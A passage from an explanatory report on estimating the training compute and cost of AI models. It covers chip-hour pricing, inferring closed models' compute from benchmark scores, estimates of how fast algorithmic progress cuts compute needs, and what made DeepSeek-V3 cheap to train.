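The last input is the price of a chip-hour. Denain and Wu use rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00, with a 10% chance that the true price is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. Owning the chips is cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost to a very large cloud company at $1.17 per H100-hour in July 2026. The rental price is a better guide to what a new competitor would pay, while the ownership cost is better for a company like Google that runs its own data centres. A lab with a large long-term rental contract may pay something in between.

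Denain and Wu convert compute into cost with this formula:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP of compute in 16-bit on H100s or H800s would take 2.8 million chip-hours at peak speed. The table gives the cost in millions of dollars at more realistic utilizations.

| Utilization | Chip-hours | Owned, $1.17 | Rented, $1.50 | Rented, $3.00 |
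|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18.7 million | 21.9 | 28.1 | 56.2 |
| 35% | 8.0 million | 9.4 | 12.0 | 24.1 |
| 54% | 5.2 million | 6.1 | 7.8 | 15.6 |

Within Denain and Wu's ranges, the cost is between $12 million and $56 million, a factor of 4.7. Utilization contributes a factor of 2.3 and price a factor of 2, so neither clearly dominates. But a run is unlikely to have both the worst utilization and the highest price. If the two are independent, the 80% interval is about $15 million to $45 million. The cost would be only $6 million for a lab that owned its chips and matched the best benchmark utilization.

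For most closed models, uncertainty about training compute affects the cost estimate much more than uncertainty about utilization. Even a compute estimate that Epoch AI grades Confident has a range spanning a factor of nine. For an estimate graded Likely and centred on 10²⁵ FLOP, the 80% interval for the cost is roughly $4 million to $170 million. The compute estimate accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance on a logarithmic scale, so a better utilization figure would barely narrow the interval. When an open model's chip-hours are published, they can be priced without estimating compute or utilization. For DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million hours, the same range of rental prices gives $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

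An open developer's cost per operation can't replace these steps, because it depends on that developer's chips, prices and software. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining cost about $1.6 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. Applying that rate to a Gemini model would assume that Google rented H800s at $2 an hour and ran DeepSeek's 8-bit software on them.

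## Reading a closed model's compute off benchmark scores

In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude 3 on a separate list of models whose training compute was unknown. Epoch AI has since estimated that the largest version, Claude 3 Opus, took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵. It made both estimates by working out how much compute a documented model would need to get the same benchmark scores.

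### The procedure

Epoch AI describes roughly these steps:

1. Collect models with known training compute, nearly all of them open, and their scores on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, plot score against the logarithm of training compute and fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid.
3. Find the closed model's score on the curve and read off the compute at that point.
4. Do this for every benchmark the closed model has taken, and use the median.
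5. Cross-validate: leave out a model with known compute, estimate it from the others, and compare.
6. Combine the result with whatever is known about the developer's chips.

The curve is S-shaped because a score can't go much below random guessing or above 100%. Forecasters can straighten it by replacing the score with its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

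log-odds of score = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

The slope b is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. For two models on the same line, this gives

closed compute ÷ open compute = 10^(difference in log-odds ÷ b)

Suppose an open model scores 60% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and a closed model scores 70%. Their log-odds are 0.41 and 0.85, a difference of 0.44. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that log-odds on this test rise by 0.79 with each tenfold increase in compute. Dividing 0.44 by 0.79 gives 0.56, so the closed model would have used 10^0.56, or about 3.6, times the open model's compute.

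The slope varies with the benchmark and with the models in the fit. At a slope of 0.467, the same two scores imply 8.8 times the compute. Both estimates assume that the two labs are equally efficient. If the closed lab is three times as efficient, the estimates fall to 1.2 and 2.9 times. A ten-point lead could therefore mean that the closed lab used anywhere from 1.2 to 8.8 times as much compute.

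A forecaster who ignores release dates will usually fit too steep a slope of benchmark score against compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The steep slope then makes the estimated difference in compute between models too small.

### What the theory supports

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) make the best theoretical case for the method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in a similar way. They found that a single underlying factor, which they interpret as general capability, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and that three factors together explained about 97%.

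Within each family, general capability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The lines differed between families:

capability ≈ θ × log(training compute) + ν

Each model family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. A closed model's scores are enough to estimate its capability but not its family's θ and ν.

Ruan and colleagues choose a reference family, Llama 2, and estimate how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. They call this the model's Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs. It expresses capability in units of compute, and they don't claim that it equals the compute the developer used. Epoch AI does estimate the developer's compute. It uses a mixed group of documented models instead of Llama 2 and assumes that the closed lab is about as efficient as that group.

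Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted how larger models would do on harder tasks. Predictions from the capability factors were accurate, and they later held up for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out after the paper. Predictions from training compute were much worse, probably because compute isn't comparable across model families. So a model's benchmark scores are much more closely linked to its scores on other benchmarks than to its training compute.

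### Choosing the reference models

To estimate the training compute of closed models from 2024, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to documented models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It first fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models alone, then kept the models that scored as well or better for their compute. It reasoned that methods improve over time and that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were probably more efficient than Llama 3. Including older, less efficient models would have lowered the curves and led Epoch AI to overestimate the closed models' compute.

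The choice of reference model matters a great deal, as GPT-4 illustrates. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI measured 51% for Llama 3.1 405B and 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Llama was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the 18-point gap implies 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate from hardware and training time is 17 times higher. OpenAI released GPT-4 sixteen months before Llama 3.1, so using Llama as the reference assumes OpenAI had methods it probably didn't have yet.

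The Llama 3 filter is a reasonable way to avoid the opposite mistake with newer models, but it only sets a minimum efficiency. If OpenAI was three times as efficient as the models that passed, training GPT-4o took 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 3.8 × 10²⁵. Among equally efficient models, those that scored unusually well by luck, or because their developers trained them for the test, are also more likely to pass. This bias makes the curve slightly too high and the compute estimates slightly too low.

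### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI published its cross-validation results. The last three rows come from leaving out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6× too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1× too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9× too high |
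| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5× too low |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1× too low |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2× too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2× too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Applying the average error to GPT-4o gives a range of 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fivefold error gives a range of 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which extends slightly below the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold.

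These ranges are probably too narrow for a closed model. Every model in the table is an open model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta, so the cross-validation measures how much those three developers differ from one another. Its results would be the same even if every closed lab were three times as efficient as the open developers.

Using many benchmarks reduces random error. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured 49% for GPT-4o, two points below Llama 3.1 405B, and reports a standard deviation of about three points for each score. If that is the error in each score, the difference between them is uncertain by about four points, which corresponds to a factor of two in compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 56% on the same test would imply 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times the 3.6 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI gets from the median of all its benchmarks.

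A developer's hardware provides an independent check on benchmark estimates. With 10,000 H100s, a developer could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) in 90 days at 40% utilization, so a benchmark estimate of 10²⁶ for its latest model would be hard to believe. Epoch AI combined hardware and benchmark evidence to estimate 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for Mistral Large 2. Hardware limits are usually less informative for the largest labs, which have far more chips than they need for any one model.

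### Where scores mislead

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to compute once models get nearly everything right. At a slope of 0.79, going from 97% to 98% implies 3.4 times as much compute, almost the same multiple as going from 60% to 70%. A few badly written questions could account for that one point. If errors in the answer key hold the fitted curve below 100%, a closed model can score above the curve's maximum, and then no amount of compute on the curve corresponds to its score. Very low scores are also a poor guide. Most models with less than 10²⁴ FLOP score near or below chance on GPQA Diamond, and Denain attributes some of the worst scores to models failing to understand the question format.

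Developers can also raise a score by training for the test. If open developers did this, their curve is too high and the estimate of the closed model's compute is too low, but if the closed lab did it, the estimate is too high. Mathematics benchmarks may be especially prone to this. After accounting for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as efficient on a set of difficult mathematics problems. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. The median across benchmarks protects against this only if most of the benchmarks are unaffected.

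Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, causes a similar problem. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the September 2024 version of Flash scored 49% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests, the same as GPT-4o. The method would therefore estimate about the same compute for both models from that benchmark, even if Flash's own training run was much smaller. Whether this is an error depends partly on whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data, which Epoch AI considers unclear.

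Reasoning models are a more serious difficulty. OpenAI's o1 works through a problem at length before answering, so its score depends on the compute it uses to answer as well as the compute used to train it. A single score can't separate the two, so Epoch AI did not apply the method to o1 or o3. A sigmoid can still describe reinforcement learning (RL), the stage that teaches models to reason this way. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits one to the share of held-out problems a model solves as its RL compute grows. But those curves describe progress within a training run, on problems of the same kind as the training problems, and their ceiling must also be fitted. An outsider who has only a closed model's public scores can't place it on such a curve.

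The method is also weak for very large models. The largest documented open training run is still Llama 3.1 405B's, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so any higher estimate is an extrapolation. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. But Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI had historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. At that rate, half a generation would take about ten times GPT-4's compute, putting GPT-4.5 near 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the listed figure. The pattern may not have held for GPT-4.5, but there is no open model of that size to check the estimate against.

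### Why the results can't be reused

Compute estimates that Epoch AI derives from benchmark scores can't show how scores depend on compute. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's compute by assuming that the model sits on the documented models' curve. Adding that estimate to the data and refitting would make the curve look better supported without adding any information about compute. Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude these estimates from such analyses, and its database records the estimation method so that they can. Its own chart of GPQA scores also excludes them, listing GPT-4o's compute as not known and leaving Claude 3.5 Sonnet's blank.

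The same problem affects comparisons of efficiency. Dividing GPT-4o's capability by its estimated compute will show that OpenAI is about as efficient as the reference models, because Epoch AI assumed this when it made the estimate. A finding that closed and open labs are equally efficient therefore tells readers little until they know where the closed labs' compute figures came from.

### Combined indices and the models of 2026

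The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several of the same tests, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum, so harder benchmarks can still distinguish models after older ones saturate. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does not assume how capability depends on training compute, which avoids one form of circularity when estimating compute from scores.

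A better measure of capability still has to be converted into compute, and the conversion rate is very uncertain. Llama 2 70B took ten times as much compute as Llama 2 7B and scores 19 points higher in Epoch AI's December 2025 table. Llama 3.1 405B took about fifty times as much as Llama 3.1 8B and scores only 12 points higher, or about 7 points per tenfold increase. Since January 2026, the best closed models have led the best open models by an average of 8 points. At the Llama 2 rate, that lead implies 2.6 times as much compute, and at the Llama 3.1 rate about 13 times, before any adjustment for efficiency. The scores are also uncertain, and the interval for Llama 3.1 405B runs from 115 to 131.

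Recent open models don't help much in converting benchmark scores to compute, because their training runs are so similar in size. Epoch AI lists eight released between May 2025 and January 2026 with estimated compute between 4.0 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their ECI scores range from 140.8 to 148.2, a gap nearly as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Because their compute varies so little, a curve fitted to these models would mostly reflect differences in method and post-training. Comparisons with closed models can be even more misleading. xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5, but Epoch AI's speculative compute estimate for Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about 120 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2.

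Epoch AI seems to have largely stopped using the method for the strongest closed models. The same table leaves training compute blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026. For some earlier reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI had already said only that training probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its reasons were that the developers had enough chips and had probably started from a model at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

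## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

GPT-4 scored 18 points below Llama 3.1 405B on GPQA Diamond. Converting that gap into compute put GPT-4 at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 17 times below the estimate from OpenAI's hardware and training time. Llama came out sixteen months later, and better training methods probably explain much of the difference. Open models usually match closed ones some months late, so a forecaster has to correct for the delay:

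closed model's compute ≈ open model's compute × rᵗ

Here t is the lag in years, and r is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If r is 3, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ a year ago. If the closed model is newer, t is negative and the correction lowers the estimate. The formula assumes open and closed labs are equally efficient at any given date.

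For GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the two estimates agree if r is about 8. But this value comes from one pair of models on one benchmark, and GPT-4's compute is uncertain. Estimates of r from larger sets of models mostly range from about 3 to 60.

### Estimates from past models

The simplest method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line to the decline. Hernandez and Brown did something similar for image recognition in 2020, using re-implementations of 15 open-source models. They found that matching AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a fall of about 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that this kind of result depends on the level chosen. Better methods seem to matter little if early models could have reached the level with a little more compute, but seem to explain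 nearly everything if those models might have needed almost unlimited compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted one equation to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured capability as loss on two standard collections of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. Their equation is roughly

loss = E + A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β

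E is the loss that no model can get below, and the other two terms are the added loss from having too few parameters and too little data. Ho and colleagues calculate the effective parameter and data counts by multiplying the real counts by factors that grow exponentially with the year. A 2023 model is therefore treated as equivalent to a larger 2012 model trained on more text. The fitted growth rates imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8x a year, usually rounded to 3x.

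This is the best-known estimate, but it is very uncertain. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Ho and colleagues' later NeurIPS version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5x to 64x a year. The equation treats all labs as having equally good methods at any given date. Researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The data also end in 2023 and cover only pretraining.

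*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* repeats the exercise with newer models and a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks. It assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because Meta trained each family with a single recipe. The average is 0.168. Among models that set a capability record when they came out, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x a year.

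Small changes in k have a large effect because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The paper reports several variants:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama | 5× | 2–10× |
| k from Llama 2 | 4× | 1–10× |
| k from Llama 3.1 | 20× | 7–50× |
| Average k of the three families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Average k, most efficient models rather than most capable | 9× | 3–40× |
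| k from all models with compute estimates | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| k and yearly progress fitted together | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× | 2–400× |

The paper can't explain why Llama 3.1 gained so little from extra compute. The less capability extra compute adds, the more of the industry's progress the fit attributes to better methods. Estimating k from all models has the opposite problem, because it ignores release dates and so attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

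The direct comparisons are even less stable. Among models with capability scores from 1.3 to 1.6, the compute needed fell 300x a year. Moving the range up slightly, to 1.4–1.7, reduces that to 10x. A single inefficient model can also distort the result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and an estimated five times less compute. Extrapolating that to a year would give a fall of 5¹²x, or more than 200 million times.

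The highest published range comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that were the most compute-efficient of their time. It estimates that the compute needed for a given capability fell 16x to 60x a year, including gains from post-training. According to Epoch AI, the median across capability levels is 16x, and the MIRI author's overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. At one capability level, the line gives 30,000x.

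The MIRI estimate lacks compute figures for many closed models, so a line may have to start from a model that used an unusually large amount of compute, such as Grok. The defence in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* was that capability levels without such models also show falls of about 16x to 26x. Other biases remain because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and to reason at length before answering.

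Some other evidence supports lower rates. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU. From that comparison, Epoch AI calculates that the compute needed falls 2x to 5x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, notes that three sources agree on 3x to 4x: Ho and colleagues, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a study of the falling price of using open models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price study measures the cost of running models and the other two concern training.

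In the Epoch AI review, Ho's best guess is now that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He adds that his estimate might change from one day to the next.

### Removing the innovations one at a time

The gains in the fits are hard to reconcile with what developers changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if the compute needed fell 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Yet both are Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and their designs are fairly similar.

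In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced one component at a time in a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with an alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest compute saving, 1.87x, came from normalizing the numbers inside the network before each layer's computation instead of after it. The AdamW optimizer, which decides how far to adjust each parameter, saved 1.67x compared with an older optimizer. Newer ways of encoding word positions saved 1.44x, a newer activation function 1.17x, and the schedule for changing the learning rate less than 1.05x.

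Multiplying these gains together can overstate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of the components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times expected from multiplying the separate results. They attribute the difference to modern components working well together, so that putting one old component into a modern model does more damage than putting it into an old model.

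They then trained modern Transformers, early Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, with up to 29 million parameters to see how the gains change with scale. The part of the loss above the achievable minimum falls in proportion to compute^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and compute^−0.067 for the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the modern Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The two Transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the changes made since 2017 help about as much at one scale as at another.

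Extrapolating these curves to a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gains since 2012:

- 352x from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7x from a better split of compute between parameters and data, after DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that the earlier rule made models too large
- 2.6x from everything else they included, mostly mixtures of experts

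The total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it.

If this is right, a forecaster shouldn't use a historical average to compare two recent models. Open and closed developers had both adopted Transformers and the Chinchilla correction by 2023, so neither change explains why a 2026 model needs less compute than a 2025 one. A historical average can even show continuing progress when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x, but their advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, only because the gap between Transformers and LSTMs widens with scale.

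The main objection is the length of the extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the largest runs used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those for LSTMs less than 10¹⁷, so the conclusion about 2023 relies on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues checked how much this matters by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranges from 485x to 35,860x, but the annual gain only from 1.8x to 2.6x. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers know much less about how to tune them at large scale.

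A more serious limitation for forecasters is that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test training data or post-training. They cite earlier work suggesting that better data improved efficiency by up to about 3x, but leave it out of their total. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data is the main cause of the measured gains, though new architectures and optimizers had recently begun to contribute more. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily and generate synthetic text to teach the skills they want.

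In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this directly. They trained models on combinations of model recipes and public datasets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data reduced the compute needed by 12x and the newest model recipe by 3.7x. Using both reduced it by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, well below the 44x expected from multiplying the two reductions. Gundlach and colleagues found much the same for individual components.

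The low yearly rate probably understates progress in large models. Patel and Han note that many innovations mainly keep large runs stable, a benefit that small experiments can't show. They also didn't test synthetic data. On the other hand, careful filtering may matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to also learn from mediocre text.

### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

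Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is how much more the leading labs can get from their largest training runs by improving their methods. If every improvement saved the same factor of compute at every scale, one value of r would describe both.

Distillation makes catch-up progress faster. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. That is a more than 30-fold reduction, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. But because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, it helps labs that are behind reach that model's level with less compute, and does much less to help the leading lab train something better than its own best model.

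Scale-dependent improvements have the opposite effect, because a small open developer that adopts them would save less compute than the labs with the largest runs.

A series of open models mostly measures catch-up progress, since open models usually reach capabilities that a closed model reached first. MIRI's range also describes catch-up progress, so it does not imply that a leading lab could keep its compute fixed for a year and get the results of a run 16 to 60 times as large. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is closer to a measure of frontier progress, because it uses models that set capability records and excludes those known to be distilled. On that estimate, better methods would add about 0.3 capability units a year without any extra compute, slightly more than half the actual improvement at the frontier.

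The lag correction compares the compute needed for one capability at two dates, so it needs the catch-up rate. A forecaster projecting the next frontier model needs the frontier rate instead. MIRI's line runs through the most efficient models of each period, so applying its rate to an open reference model that used compute wastefully would overestimate the closed model's compute.

### Correcting for a nine-month lag

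Suppose an open model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP matches a closed model that came out nine months earlier. The table shows how the estimate changes with the rate, and includes a four-month lag for comparison.

| Yearly fall | Basis | Correction for 4 months | Correction for 9 months | Closed model's compute, 9-month lag (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.3× | 1.7× | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |
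| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 1.4× | 2.3× | 9.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.8× | 3.8× | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.2× | 5.6× | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 16× | MIRI, low end | 2.5× | 8.0× | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 60× | MIRI, high end | 3.9× | 21.6× | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |

If the two models were released nine months apart, raising the assumed rate from 3x to 60x a year increases the estimate almost tenfold. At 3x, the estimate for the closed model is just below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 6x it is well above it. If the models were released four months apart, the estimates at 3x and 60x differ by a factor of only 2.7. Forecasters should therefore choose a reference model released as close as possible to the closed one, even if its capabilities match slightly less well.

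The lag should be measured between the dates when the developers settled their training methods, but outsiders rarely know those dates. A closed lab may also keep a finished model for months before releasing it. If the true lag is two months longer than the gap between releases, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.2 if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year, and by a factor of about two if it falls 60x a year.

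For recent models, 3x a year is probably too low because it comes from pretraining before 2024 and excludes the gains from reasoning training. 60x a year seems too high unless the open developer relied heavily on a stronger model's outputs. A range of 3x to 16x a year is more defensible. Over nine months, that means multiplying the open model's compute by 2.3 to 8.

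## What the DeepSeek-V3 and R1 results changed in 2024–2025

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, with a report that gave the model's size, the amount of training data and the GPU-hours used. The report described V3's performance as roughly level with that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and estimated its training cost at $5.576 million. Much of the later debate was about whether that cost was surprising, given how fast training costs were already falling.

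### From a technical report to a market fall

At first, mostly specialists paid attention to DeepSeek-V3. Simon Willison pointed out in *DeepSeek v3* that Llama 3.1 405B had taken 11 times as many GPU-hours to train. He concluded that a developer could now train a frontier-class model, at least by 2024 standards, for less than $6 million.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which is V3 with added reinforcement learning to make it reason at length before answering. It performed similarly to OpenAI's o1, which had been available in preview since September. Unlike V3, R1 caught the general public's attention. Many people took the $5.6 million to mean that DeepSeek had matched companies that spend billions, and some concluded that the industry had bought far too many GPUs. NVIDIA's shares fell about 17% on 27 January, a drop Dario Amodei called "baffling" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*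 (2025).

The timing is odd because the cost figure had been public for a month and didn't cover R1. DeepSeek didn't give a figure for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Amodei suspects that R1 became famous partly because users could read its reasoning, which OpenAI hid in o1.

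### What made V3 cheap

V3's low training cost came mainly from its mixture-of-experts design, which uses many small experts instead of a few large ones, plus shared experts that process every token. A router picks eight of the small experts for each token, so only 5.5% of the parameters are active at a time.

Keeping the experts equally busy is difficult. If the router favours a few of them, the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually penalise imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses between them. After each training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. According to Graphcore Research's *DeepSeek-V3 & DeepSeek-R1 Technical Reports*, this method improved benchmark results by about 1.5% in DeepSeek's tests. Training the model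 to predict an extra token ahead improved them by 2% on average, with a range from −1% to +8%.

The 8-bit arithmetic saved chip time but didn't reduce the number of operations. An 8-bit format covers a narrow range of values, so one extreme number can ruin the precision of all the numbers that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small block of numbers its own scale. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. To fix this, DeepSeek moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. Patel and Nishball's benchmarks imply that 8-bit training is 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as 16-bit. If that held for V3, a 16-bit run would have cost about $7 million to $9 million.

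Latent attention probably contributed little to the low training cost. When a language model generates text, it stores "keys" and "values" for all the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Latent attention compresses these into a much smaller vector, which cuts the memory needed by about 93.3%, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits latent attention with making the model efficient to run, and its mixture-of-experts design with making it economical to train.

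DeepSeek didn't publish a breakdown of the total saving, and Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, says it is debatable which technique mattered most. The earlier comparison with Llama 3.1 405B gives a partial answer, since nearly all of the saving there came from using fewer active parameters. The 8-bit arithmetic and the communication software only made up for the H800's slower links and the difficulty of running the model's experts on many machines.

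That doesn't explain how V3 could match a model with 11 times as many active parameters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixtures of experts and a few smaller changes gave a 2.6x gain for a typical 2023 run. If the gain for V3 was similar, better data and post-training probably explain much of the remaining gap. V3's post-training included outputs from R1, and Patel and colleagues believe that some of the training data came from OpenAI's models.

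Most of these techniques already existed. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture-of-experts design back to Google's GShard in 2020 and Mistral's Mixtral in January 2024, and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough. DeepSeek had introduced latent attention in V2, in May 2024. Patel and colleagues say leading US labs had been training in 8-bit for some time, but expected those labs to copy DeepSeek's other improvements almost immediately. Forecasters therefore can't tell how much of V3's efficiency was new to the closed labs.

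### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a DeepSeek competitor, and he wrote his essay to defend US controls on chip exports to China. Those controls would have looked much less useful if a Chinese company had matched American labs at a tiny fraction of the cost, so he had reasons to call V3 unremarkable. But unlike outsiders, he knew what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost to train.

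He writes that Sonnet is a mid-sized model that "cost a few $10M's to train", and that its training didn't involve a larger or more expensive model. His argument then goes as follows:

1. Anthropic trained Sonnet 9–12 months before the essay, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. V3 therefore came close to US models that were 7–10 months older.
2. The cost of reaching a given capability falls about 4x a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by now cost 3 to 4 times less.
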